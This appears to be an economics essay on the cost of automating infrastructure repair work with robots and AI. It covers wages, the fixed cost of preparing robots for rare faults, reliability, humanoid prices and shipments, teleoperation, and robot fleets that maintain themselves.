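As machines get cheaper, they eventually take over the simplest tasks too. In the table, this happens when a machine costs $8 an hour, unless a filter worker's cost has fallen below $12 by then. After that, further automation hurts the least skilled workers most, because they have no low-paid task left to fall back on.

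The takeover happens only if even the least skilled workers perform better relative to machines in the most complex tasks than in the simplest ones. If machines are relatively worst at the simplest tasks, those tasks stay with people indefinitely. This condition depends on what machines are good at rather than on pay, and in the model low wages alone only delay the takeover.

Much infrastructure work isn't at the bottom of the pay scale. People who repair equipment in powerhouses and substations earn almost twice as much as general maintenance workers. If robots were equally good at both jobs, firms would rather automate substation repair first. The model also leaves out the cost of developing a machine for a particular task, which matters much more for repairing a substation fault than for changing a filter every month.

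### Which way AI pushes the price of repair work

Only about 4 percent of US workers have jobs in installation, maintenance and repair. If AI displaced just 5 percent of other workers and they all moved into these jobs, this workforce would more than double. Davidson and Hadshar expect a large shift of this kind, and count on it to double the amount of physical work people do.

A figure from farming gives a rough idea of what this could do to pay. Clemens and colleagues cite a review in which the typical study found that farmers hire about 5 percent more workers when wages fall by 10 percent. If employers of repair workers responded the same way, pay would have to fall by about 20 percent to create jobs for 10 percent more people. An hour of maintenance labor would then cost US private employers about $39 instead of $48.79. The robot that takes five hours to do a worker's two-hour repair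 would have to cost less than $15.60 an hour to be cheaper than the worker, down from $19.50.

Some repair jobs are hard for newcomers to enter, though. Line workers need up to three years of apprenticeship, and many former office workers couldn't climb poles or wouldn't want to. They would probably start with jobs that people can learn in weeks, such as swapping servers and changing filters. AI could open more jobs to them by guiding beginners through repairs with a camera and an earpiece. That would hold back robots because more people could do each job, which would lower the wage, and each worker would finish sooner.

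Other forces make repair work more expensive. Companies that build data centers, power plants and grid connections need many of the same electricians and mechanics who maintain the existing ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects annual openings for maintenance workers equal to roughly a tenth of the current workforce. With that many jobs to fill each year, employers can quickly run short of workers after a wave of retirements or a few small classes of apprentices.

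Former office workers could make simple indoor maintenance cheaper at the same time as construction makes high-voltage work more expensive. Firms would then have little reason to automate the tasks that are probably easiest for robots, and a strong reason to automate some of the hardest.

In the longer run, the reservation wage matters more than the number of people looking for work, because it sets the floor for pay. Acemoglu and Loebbing note that if automation drove pay below that floor, low-skilled workers would leave the labor force and machines would take over the simplest tasks sooner. Restrepo's wage ceiling is the upper limit, so a person can keep a repair job only while their reservation wage is below it. Cheaper or faster robots lower the ceiling. If AI makes most people richer, through investments or government payments, the reservation wage rises, because people with a comfortable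 income want more pay for dangerous work at night. Both changes narrow the range of wages at which people can keep the job.

It might not happen this way if the owners of AI companies keep most of the gains. The reservation wage would then fall along with the ceiling, because people who lost their office jobs and received little support would accept lower pay than they do now. How soon people stop maintaining the grid depends partly on how governments distribute the gains. Generous payments would make it happen sooner by letting people turn down the work.

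### A delay or a permanent stop

If wages halve, a machine has to become half as expensive before firms will buy it. That takes between six and seven years if the machine's cost per finished job falls by 10 percent a year, about three years at 20 percent, and more than 13 at 5 percent. Wages can't keep halving, because they eventually reach the reservation wage, the lowest pay workers will accept, so low pay can't hold off a steadily improving machine forever.

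The tractor is the best-known test of this reasoning. According to Stokey (2018), tractor prices fell sharply early on, but most farmers still didn't buy one. Farm wages were roughly constant until 1930, fell slightly, and then rose sharply in the 1940s. Manuelli and Seshadri argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that farmers had good reason to wait. A standard economic model reproduces the pace at which tractors spread between 1910 and 1960. Tractors kept improving, and horses, which needed more labor, became relatively unprofitable only once wages rose.

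Wages weren't the only obstacle, however. *Scale versus scope in the diffusion of new technology* (2018) attributes the spread of tractors to growth in both their uses and their number of users. Early tractors couldn't do all the jobs horses did on a corn farm, at any price. By the 1930s, manufacturers had a general-purpose design that could replace every horse and mule on such a farm. Tractors therefore became more capable not long before labor became more expensive, and it is hard to say how widely they would have spread through falling prices alone.

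The cleanest evidence would come from places where repair workers' wages stay low while robots that can already do their jobs get cheaper. If firms there start buying robots a few years after firms in high-wage areas do, low pay was only causing a delay. If they never start, even when a robot costs clearly less per finished job, something else is stopping them. The cost comparison has to include installation, since the robot itself was only about a quarter of the total cost in Fornino and Manera's spot-welding data.

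Cheap labor can't explain why utilities still employ the specialists who keep the grid running. A utility that pays a substation repairer $100,000 a year has long had a strong reason to replace her. She still has the job because robots can't do it, or because it would cost too much to prepare them for faults that may occur only once in several years.

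## What it costs to automate rare and irregular tasks

Before a robot can repair a substation fault, someone has to prepare it for that fault. Engineers fit a suitable tool, train or program the control software, and test the result. This costs the same whether the robot then does the job ten times or ten thousand times. If *F* is this fixed cost, *s* the saving on each job and *N* the number of jobs, preparing the robot pays only if

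*N* × *s* > *F*.

If preparing a robot for a task costs $200,000 and the robot saves $100 each time, it has to do the task 2,000 times before the firm recovers its money. A general-purpose robot that can learn the same task for $2,000 has to do it 20 times.

A fault that is rare for a small owner can be common for a large one. If a type of transformer develops a certain fault once every four years, the owner of a single transformer will never reach the 2,000 repairs needed to recover the $200,000. A utility with 10,000 such transformers has 2,500 of these faults a year and recovers the money in about ten months. With the $2,000 robot, an owner needs only 80 transformers to break even within a year. Irregular faults are harder to automate profitably, because when equipment breaks in a different way each time, the cost of each preparation has to be recovered from only a few jobs.

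### The price of a failed repair

The saving per job also depends on how often repairs fail. Suppose a failed repair causes an outage that costs $50,000. Failures then add an average of $500 to the cost of each job if the robot succeeds 99 percent of the time, and $50 if it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time.

Human technicians also fail. Suppose a technician costs $150 a job and succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. Her failures add an average of $250 a job, which brings the full cost to $400. The robot costs $50 a job to run.

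| Robot's success rate | Full cost per job | Saving per job | Jobs needed if F = $200,000 | Jobs needed if F = $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $550 | −$150 | never pays | never pays |
| 99.5% | $300 | $100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 99.9% | $100 | $300 | 667 | 7 |

The robot can be slightly less reliable than the technician and still match her on cost, because it is cheaper to run. In this example, it matches her at 99.3 percent reliability. Below that, it loses money no matter how often the fault occurs or how little the preparation costs.

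The robot's success rate on a rare fault may be unknown. If it does a job 25 times without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence, which would add over $5,600 to the average cost of each job. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 successes in a row. A fault that occurs ten times a year happens too rarely for that, so engineers have to rehearse the job on spare equipment or in simulation, which raises the fixed cost. The technician's 99.5 percent success rate is also a guess, because she may never have seen the fault before.

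Failures cost much less if the robot notices a problem and stops before doing damage. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organization Epoch AI, describes an Amazon warehouse arm that calls for a person when it can't handle an item. The firm then pays for human help instead of an outage, as long as someone is available to come.

### Keeping people for the exceptions

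If a crew on standby costs $400,000 a year, each call costs $400 when there are 1,000 calls a year and $40,000 when there are ten. With only ten calls, the crew's skills also fade from lack of practice unless the firm pays for drills.

At a hypothetical site, one crew has time to do all of a year's repairs, 1,000 of them routine and ten exceptional. Robots can do the routine repairs for $50 each.

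| Arrangement | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| The crew does everything | $400,000 |
| Robots do routine repairs, the site keeps its own crew on standby | $450,000 |
| Robots do routine repairs, 20 sites share a crew | $70,000 |
| Robots do everything, at $200,000 to prepare for each exception | $450,000 |
| Robots do everything, at $2,000 to prepare for each exception | $54,000 |

The last two rows assume that the same ten faults recur every year, that the firm spreads the preparation cost over five years, and that the robots are as reliable as the crew.

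If the site has to keep its own crew, it is better off with less automation. It pays the crew whether or not there is work, so giving the routine repairs to robots adds $50,000 to its costs without reducing the payroll. The routine work also keeps the crew in practice. A remote power plant might have to keep its own crew if no outside crew could reach it in time.

Sharing a crew among 20 such sites is far cheaper. The crew handles 200 exceptions a year, so each call costs $2,000 plus travel. This works only if the sites have similar equipment and don't all break down at once, as they might in a regional storm. Sharing cuts the number of people on standby by 95 percent, but all 20 sites still depend on the people who remain.

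As with crews kept only for storms, high standby costs can lead a firm to remove people altogether. If robots learn nine of the ten exceptions, a firm that keeps a crew at the site still pays the full $400,000, so automating the tenth is worth up to $400,000 a year. Instead of repairing broken equipment, the firm could also replace it or put up with the outages. If that cost $30,000 each time, or $300,000 a year, the firm would save money by dismissing the crew even though no robot could do its work.

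### How often the fixed cost is too high

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how often the break-even rule stops firms from automating. They studied 414 tasks that computer vision could do in US businesses, such as checking products for defects, and asked people familiar with each task how accurately it had to be done. They then estimated what a system that accurate would cost and compared that with the pay of the workers it would replace.

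Their opening example is a bakery where five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their work checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. In their model, engineering one system costs $1,765,000 at the start, and maintaining it costs $242,840 a year. Over the five years they expect a system to last, the total is about $2.9 million in today's money, against savings of about $65,000.

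Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate tasks accounting for only 23 percent of the pay for vision work. If data and computing were free and the engineering minimal, the share would still be 49 percent, because most firms don't have enough of any one task. If a single system did each task for the whole economy, the share would be 88 percent. They doubted that suppliers would reach that scale soon, since they would have to win over thousands of separate firms and get access to their data.

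In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the same team expect automation to come in two phases. Firms first automate tasks where it is already profitable, and progress then slows until costs fall substantially or new business models spread. The length of the slow phase depends heavily on how fast costs fall. In the 2024 simulations, half of vision tasks would be worth automating by 2026 if costs fell by 50 percent a year, but fewer than half would be by 2042 if costs fell by 10 percent a year.

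Those estimates use prices from 2022 and 2023 and assume that firms either automate a task completely or leave it alone. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. In this model, separate firms would automate 10.8 percent of the work, measured by pay, and would fully automate only 2.4 percent. The two models measure different things, so the drop from 23 percent isn't a trend.

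Partial automation is attractive because the last few points of accuracy are expensive. For a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a part is defective, a small system replaces 80 percent of the labor. A system 20 times larger, with four times the data and five times as many training steps, raises that to 91 percent. With 500 possible answers, the small system replaces 35 percent of the labor and the larger one replaces 75 percent. Diagnosing an unusual fault is probably more like the task with 500 answers.

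Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only where each firm needs its own system. If one system serves the whole economy, firms automate 99.6 percent of the work, including 95.8 percent through full automation. If firms share systems only within their industry, the total is still 96.7 percent. A supplier that sells the same repair skill to every utility could therefore overcome most of the fixed-cost barrier, provided the utilities' equipment is similar enough. But both papers cover only recognizing things in images, and a repair robot also has to carry out the repair.

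### Production volume and neighboring steps

The same barrier appears in factories. *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales et al., 2021) models a firm that divides production into steps and assigns each to a person or a machine. In the model, people can handle many kinds of problem but can't work very fast. Machines are fast but specialised, and they are harder than people to move to another step when idle.

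At low production volumes, the firm automates nothing, because its machines would stand idle too much. At middle volumes, it automates medium-length steps. A machine doing a short step would still be idle for most of the day, while a long step involves too many kinds of problem. At high volumes, the firm automates all but the longest steps. Combemale and colleagues call this pattern the "cone of automation", and they found a version of it in a US government study from 1898 that covered 15,700 production steps for 671 products.

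In these terms, finding and fixing a rare fault is a long step at very low volume, so it should be automated last. General-purpose robots could change that because they can do other work between faults.

A machine may also take over a step it does badly because it already does the steps on either side. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a person has to check an AI system's work whenever they take it back, but one check covers any number of AI steps in a row.

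Suppose a robot pulls out a server, someone replaces the fan, and the robot puts the server back. Replacing the fan costs $10 if a technician does it and $15 if the robot does, and each check of the robot's work costs $20. Moving the server costs the same either way, so the totals here leave it out. If the technician replaces the fan, she has to check the robot's work before and after, for a total of $50. If the robot does all three steps, she checks once, for a total of $35. The firm gives the fan replacement to the robot even though the technician could do it for less, so comparative advantage no longer determines who does the job.

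Demirer and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's data on the tasks people use AI for and an AI-generated order of steps for each occupation. The steps AI did tended to be consecutive. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighboring steps. AI did fewer of the steps suited to it in occupations where those steps were scattered through the workflow.

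These are mostly computer tasks, and the results may not carry over to physical repair. If they do, repair should be slow to automate at first, because a technician constantly switches between testing, thinking and handling parts. Once machines can do most of those steps, the others could follow quickly. In the model, better AI often changes nothing until it is good enough for the firm to reorganize the whole job. So if robots do no repair work for several years, that would be weak evidence that they never will.

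### How robots perform on unfamiliar tasks

The $2,000 robot in these examples has to learn a new job with little preparation and then do it reliably. Developers report progress on the learning. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that folded a T-shirt with a robot that had never trained on laundry, about as well as expert human operators controlling that robot for the first time. The model also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person talked it through the steps. Success rates were often above 90 percent on tasks the model had trained on, and 60 to 80 percent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

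Rivière and Denain found few demonstrations in which a robot transferred a skill to new objects or places. Roboticists told them that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99 percent of the time, but those robots do simple work in buildings that firms can design around them. On a set of challenge tasks, such as opening a lock with a key, Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52 percent, mostly with less than nine hours of task-specific data. Of the tasks in the review, connecting cables inside a PC case was the closest to data-center repair, and no robot had attempted it. One robot had inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each, and the battery maker CATL claimed 99 percent reliability for plugging flexible cables into battery packs.

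Many published success rates come from very few trials. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), training without new demonstrations clearly improved a robot's success at picking a carrot off a moving conveyor under unfamiliar conditions, from 8 out of 25 trials to 17 out of 25. The true success rate after training could still be anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent. *RDT2* (2026) reports 1,000 trials of a single picking task. It also tests unfamiliar robots, objects, scenes and instructions together, and describes success in those tests as "not high".

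Larger tests compare several developers' models side by side. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) ran more than 600 paired trials of seven models at seven universities, all on one type of robot arm. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used four types of robot and made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, in September and October 2026. Evaluators made up tasks with the objects at hand, then watched two models attempt each task without knowing which models they were.

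No model succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any category of task. In a separate test with five tasks for each type of robot, the researchers gave each of five robot models 100 human demonstrations of a task and then ran 25 trials.

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks rated 1–4 out of 10 for difficulty, all models | 30.7% |
| Unfamiliar tasks rated 9–10, all models | 0.4% |
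| Best model after 100 demonstrations, low-cost arm | 82.4% |
| The same, research-grade arm | 84.0% |
| The same, two-armed robot | 93.6% |
| The same, humanoid | 0% |

Success rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. One model opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never managed to put a marker in a holder, although it had 100 demonstrations of each. Evaluators stopped two of the tests early for safety reasons.

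These were everyday tasks such as stacking bowls and closing a laptop, and most infrastructure repairs are probably harder. However, Nguyen and colleagues tested π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence, rather than π0.7. They also found that general AI models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could control the arms without training on the task. The general models got further than the specialized robot models in 394 of 901 direct comparisons and less far in 265. Svanberg and colleagues had assumed that firms would need to adapt a system to each task. The general models' results suggest that this adaptation may become unnecessary, although success rates are still far too low for a firm to rely on.

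### Teaching a task and teaching it well

Showing a robot a new task is already cheap, since nine hours of a maintenance worker's time costs an employer about $440. Even if engineers, equipment and computing cost several times that, the total might be close to the $2,000 in the example. But if each failure causes a $50,000 outage, a robot that succeeds 93.6 percent of the time adds an average of $3,200 to the cost of each job. If the robot instead always stops safely and calls the shared crew, its failures add about $130 per job.

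The number of demonstrations a robot needs may fall further. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) covers ten simulated household tasks that a robot model couldn't do at all without help. After a single demonstration, simple imitation succeeded 34 percent of the time on average, and the best new method, MIDAS, succeeded 91 percent of the time. Real repairs are a harder test because a robot that drops something can break it.

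If the RoboColosseum test were repeated and models did as well on unfamiliar tasks as they now do after 100 demonstrations, that would be an early sign that the cost of automating each new task was falling sharply. The models would still be too unreliable for infrastructure. An independent trial on repairs the robots had never trained for, at sites they had never seen, would be more convincing. It might cover 300 kinds of repair, with ten attempts at each. If preparation cost less than $2,000 per kind of repair, including practice and broken parts, and the robots failed no more than 15 of the 3,000 attempts, they would match the technician's 99.5 percent success rate at a hundredth of the old fixed cost.

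The trial would also have to report each repair separately. Robots that always failed at two of the 300 repairs and did the others perfectly would average 99.3 percent, but the firm would need to keep a crew for those two.

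## What a robot costs per hour of useful work

At US maintenance wages, a robot that needs five hours for a person's two-hour repair is worth using if it costs less than about $19.50 an hour. Robot makers usually quote a purchase price, but the hourly cost also depends on how long the robot lasts. A $30,000 robot costs $3 an hour if it works for 10,000 hours, but $30 an hour if it wears out after 1,000.

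Doubling a robot's life therefore saves as much per hour as halving its price. Ten thousand hours is five years of ordinary shifts, or about 14 months around the clock. Running the robot at night gets more done each year but uses up those hours sooner, so it does little to lower the cost per hour.

### The parts of the bill

The purchase price is only one part of the hourly cost. The whole of it is

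*C* = (*P*/*H* + *I* + *U* + *E* + *S*) / (*a* × *v*).

*C* is what a firm pays for a robot to do as much work as a person does in an hour. *P* is the robot's price and *H* is its working life in hours. Installation (*I*), upkeep (*U*), electricity and computing (*E*) and human supervision (*S*) are hourly costs. *a* is the share of scheduled time the robot spends working rather than charging or broken, and *v* is its speed relative to a person's.

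In an invented example, a $30,000 robot works at half a person's speed and is out of service a tenth of the time. One person, who costs the employer $48.79 an hour, supervises ten of these robots.

| | Robot lasts 10,000 hours | Robot lasts 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $3.00 | $30.00 |
| Installation | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Upkeep | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Electricity and computing | $1.00 | $1.00 |
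| Supervision | $4.88 | $4.88 |
| Total per scheduled hour | $11.88 | $38.88 |
| Per hour of actual work | $13.20 | $43.20 |
| Per hour of a person's work | $26.40 | $86.40 |

The durable robot costs a little over half as much as a maintenance worker, and the fragile one costs much more. With these figures, a robot has to last about 2,300 hours to match the worker's cost. Even if the robot were free, using it would cost almost $20 for each hour of a person's work, more than half of it for supervision.

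Half human speed is a fair guess for humanoid robots for now. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, reports that the founder of UBTech, a large Chinese maker of humanoids, said those in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". Deccan Herald reports that Elon Musk predicts Tesla's Optimus robot will be five times as productive as a human. That is a maker's target, and much of the gain could come from working nights and weekends.

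When a robot stops working, the lost production can cost far more than the idle robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* says that a factory with 99 percent reliability has about five hours of downtime a month, and a stopped production line can lose tens of thousands of dollars a minute. At $10,000 a minute, the monthly loss would be $3 million. Many industrial customers therefore want 99.99 percent reliability, which would cut the loss to about $30,000. Agility, a humanoid maker, claims to have reached that level in some specific applications, but not in general-purpose work.

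### Prices and shipments

Unitree, a Chinese company, lists its small G1 humanoid at $16,000 before options, according to XMAQUINA's *The 10x Thesis*, a page for investors. AgiBot, the largest maker, took in about $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot. Factory systems cost more, at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna each (roughly $105,000 to $235,000), according to a NEXERY study cited in Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. The study forecasts a price of about $60,000 by the end of the decade.

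Counts of humanoid robots differ widely. For 2025, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for commercial and professional use, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 humanoids of all kinds, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a third total. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists totals of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

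All the counts show rapid growth. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2026 by the end of September, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) expects more than 50,000 for the year, about three times as many as in 2025, which is faster than the annual doubling Cotra asked Lee to imagine. Some forecasts still look too high. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, would require more than 50,000 in the last quarter.

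Simpler mobile robots sell in much larger numbers. The IFR counted 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025. Renting them is already the dominant business model in the United States. Rental prices would be good evidence of how long robots last, because the owner loses money if a rented robot wears out early.

### What the machines do

More than 60 percent of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 went to shows, performances, research and producing training data. Another 19 percent went to greeting and guiding customers, 13 percent to factories and 5 percent to warehouses. That leaves at most 3 percent for everything else, including any repair work.

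Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places like theme parks and shops, according to ITHome. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong parks by the end of the year, and pharmacies were using robots made by Galbot in their daily business. AgiBot's industrial robots loaded machines and did assembly work for two manufacturers, but Counterpoint's analyst still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept. Counterpoint had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would take 72 percent of new humanoids in 2027, but their share in the first half of 2026 was about 18 percent.

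The IFR's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers were testing between a few robots and a few dozen per plant. The best-documented pilot is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the American company Figure used its Figure 02 humanoid to load sheet-metal parts for welding. The robots placed more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. The targets were more than 99 percent accuracy per shift and no human interventions, according to heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. Figure did not share data on how well the robots met them, according to Assembly Magazine.

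Figure's own report, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, mentions only minimal hardware failures, most often in the forearm. Figure had packed a circuit board and three moving joints into a space that got too hot. In the next model, the main computer controls the wrist motors directly.

The 1,250 hours aren't a working life, because the robots didn't all wear out at the end and may have shared the hours between them. But they are only an eighth of the 10,000 hours in the example. Longer runs are harder to interpret. Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü* reports that in May 2026 a group of Figure 03 robots sorted 249,560 parcels in about 200 hours, going off to charge after three to four hours of work. Another Figure 03 walked on a treadmill for nine days, but a cable powered it. If charging takes an hour, a firm needs five robots to keep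 four at work, even with four-hour batteries.

A robot's working life can also end because a better model comes out. Figure retired the Figure 02 on September 30, 2026, less than a year after it introduced the Figure 03.

Centrum.cz reports that no company has publicly shown that a humanoid on a car assembly line paid for itself. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* finds a wide gap between what robots do in pilots and what is commercially viable at scale.

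### Why a cheap robot can be an expensive system

Car factories have used welding robots for decades, so the robots' costs are better known. In 2015, Sirkin and colleagues at the consulting firm BCG published the cost of a typical spot-welding system in the US car industry, and Fornino and Manera break that cost down by component.

| | 2005 | 2014 | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, including software | $55,000 | $33,000 | $28,000 |
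| Safety barriers, sensors and other peripherals | $33,000 | $45,000 | $36,000 |
| Engineering, such as programming and installation | $81,000 | $46,000 | $33,000 |
| Project management | $13,000 | $9,000 | $7,000 |
| Total | $182,000 | $133,000 | $104,000 |

Between 2005 and 2014, the robot's price fell by 40 percent, but the cost of the whole system fell by 27 percent. The cost of peripherals rose by more than a third in the figures from Sirkin and colleagues, although they wrote that it was plunging. Halving the robot's price in 2014 would have saved a buyer only 12 percent of the system's cost.

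Spread over five years, the welding system's cost still came to only about $8 an hour, compared with $25 for a human welder. A flexible system that could do many kinds of work cost about $28 an hour, more than the human welder. Humanoids will have to cost less per hour than human workers if they are to take over varied repair work.

A recent breakdown from Robot Industries, which sells robots, prices a complete welding cell at $165,000. The arm and its controller account for $60,000 of that, or 36 percent. The figures are illustrative and cover a different kind of welding system, so they can't be used to tell whether the robot's share has risen since 2014.

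A general-purpose humanoid should avoid much of the installation cost, but it may still need safety barriers. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot, according to Scientific American. A technician keeping that distance couldn't work beside one in a narrow server aisle.

### Hands and touch

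A robot has a cost per hour of useful work only if it can do the job. Cotra thinks poor control software is the main reason humanoid robots do so little. Brooks thinks their makers are collecting the wrong data, using hands with too little touch sensing.

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that before machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labeling and language modeling, engineers put the raw signal into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems, for example, use methods that telephone engineers developed to compress a voice while keeping it intelligible. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch. Companies such as Figure and Tesla are instead training robots on video of people at work, which doesn't record the forces on the workers' hands.

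A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

But she did light the match, so poor touch may sometimes make a robot slow rather than useless. At a quarter of a person's speed, the durable robot in the first table would cost $52.80 to do what a person does in an hour, slightly more than the maintenance worker costs. The woman's case makes robots look better than they are, though, because she could still feel forces in her muscles and in the rest of her hand.

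Brooks also objects that nobody has built hands with jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and says most robots still use two parallel jaws or suction cups. He concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that robot makers use for training, said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years away from a solution.

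Self-driving cars don't see as well as people do, but they make up for it with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Clara Collier suggested in her discussion with Cotra and Lee that a robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with other kinds of sensing. Figure has moved in this direction with its Figure 03 robot, which has cameras in its palms and sensors that detect a force of three grams. But Cosima du Pasquier, who founded a company that makes touch technology for robots, told Fortune (2025) that a lot of research problems remain unsolved.

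The evidence for the software view is also getting stronger. In September 2026 Figure tested its control system on picking up toys, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to the system. With pretraining on recordings of human behavior, it succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent without, according to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*. Figure is investing heavily in this approach. ServerNews' *Figure AI потратит $3,5 млрд на аренду у Nscale ИИ-мощностей* reports that the company agreed to spend $3.5 billion on computing, although it had raised only about $2.3 billion in total.

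Better training clearly helped, but these chores are a weak test of Brooks's claim. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold a towel by opening and closing its hand and watching the cloth, with a precision of one to three centimeters. Plugging in a stiff connector takes far more precision, and the robot often can't see the pins.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to let a skilled person control the robot. If she can replace the connector through the robot's hands, the hands are good enough and the software needs to improve. If she can't, better software alone probably won't be enough. The test works only if she gets decent force feedback, which Holson says standard remote-control equipment doesn't provide.

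### Robots with people behind them

Remote control of this kind, or teleoperation, also lets companies use robots that can't yet work on their own. The IFR reports that humanoids in use today often require it, so some of the robots in the shipment counts let a worker do the job remotely instead of replacing the worker.

If the durable robot needed its own full-time operator, it would cost $124 for each hour of a person's work it did, instead of $26.40. A two-hour repair would then cost $248, about as much as sending a technician who has to drive three hours to get there. Teleoperation could therefore make sense at remote sites that already have a robot. Elsewhere, to compete with a local technician, the robot has to work alone about 70 percent of the time so that one operator can look after at least three robots.

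If an operator in another country costs $8 an hour, however, the robot costs about $33 for each hour of a person's work, even with one operator per robot. The owner would then have little reason to pay for better software, and the site would depend on people thousands of miles away and on a data connection that a storm could cut along with the power lines.

Operators also produce the demonstrations that robots learn from, so they may gradually make themselves unnecessary. To tell, we would need to know how many minutes of human control each robot needs per hour of work, and whether that number is falling.

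### Robots that repair robots

Robots break down too, and somebody has to fix them. Suppose a robot works *M* hours between failures. Each repair takes *r* hours of robot work, and making the replacement parts takes another *p* hours, including all the work back to the mine. A fleet can keep itself running only if

*r* + *p* < *M*,

and the share of its time left for other work is 1 − (*r* + *p*)/*M*.

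For example, a technician takes four hours to replace a robot's worn wrist, and the new part costs $500. If all of that price ultimately goes to labor at $48.79 an hour, producing the part takes about ten hours of human work. Robots working at half human speed would need about 8 hours for the repair and 20 to produce the part.

| Hours between failures | Time spent on repairs and parts | Time left for other work |
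|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 97% |
| 100 | 28% | 72% |
| 40 | 70% | 30% |
| 20 | 140% | none, and the fleet shrinks |

The fleet also has to replace robots that wear out completely. By the same rough method, a $30,000 robot takes about 615 hours of human work to build, or 1,230 hours of robot work. If robots last 10,000 hours, building replacements takes 12 percent of the fleet's time. If they last 1,000 hours, each robot wears out before it has done enough work to replace itself. Building a robot could take more hours than this estimate, since workers in Chinese factories earn less than American technicians, or fewer, since part of the price covers profit and materials.

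Lee suggested that an AI that needed only about a thousand robots could manage with ones that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them. A small fleet can last longer on a stock of spare parts than a large one, but it will still shrink if repairing the robots and supplying parts takes more work than the robots can do.

This assumes that robots can do every step. If they can't make or fit one essential part, the fleet stops when the spares run out. Today's humanoids are hard even for people to take apart. When Figure retired the Figure 02, it sent most of the remaining robots to a foundry in Finland for recycling because their custom parts were hard to remove.

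Firms would probably automate robot repair if they could. The technician charges $195 for the four-hour job, which adds only 20 cents an hour to the cost of a robot that fails every 1,000 hours. But the durable robot in the first table would do the same job for about $106, so a firm that spent $2,000 on preparation would recover the money after 23 repairs.

### How far costs could fall

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimates what humanoids might cost if they could do human jobs. He starts from a price of about $100,000 per robot and production of 10,000 robots a year. The price of solar panels fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of production, and estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 percent. At 20 percent, ten doublings would bring the price of a robot down to about $10,000. Since a robot uses much less material than a car, he thinks $1,000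 to $2,000 is eventually plausible.

If a $10,000 robot works around the clock for three years, the hardware costs about 40 cents an hour. Todd adds about another 40 cents for maintenance and 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects that to become negligible within six years. He estimates the total at less than $1 an hour, and perhaps less than 20 cents.

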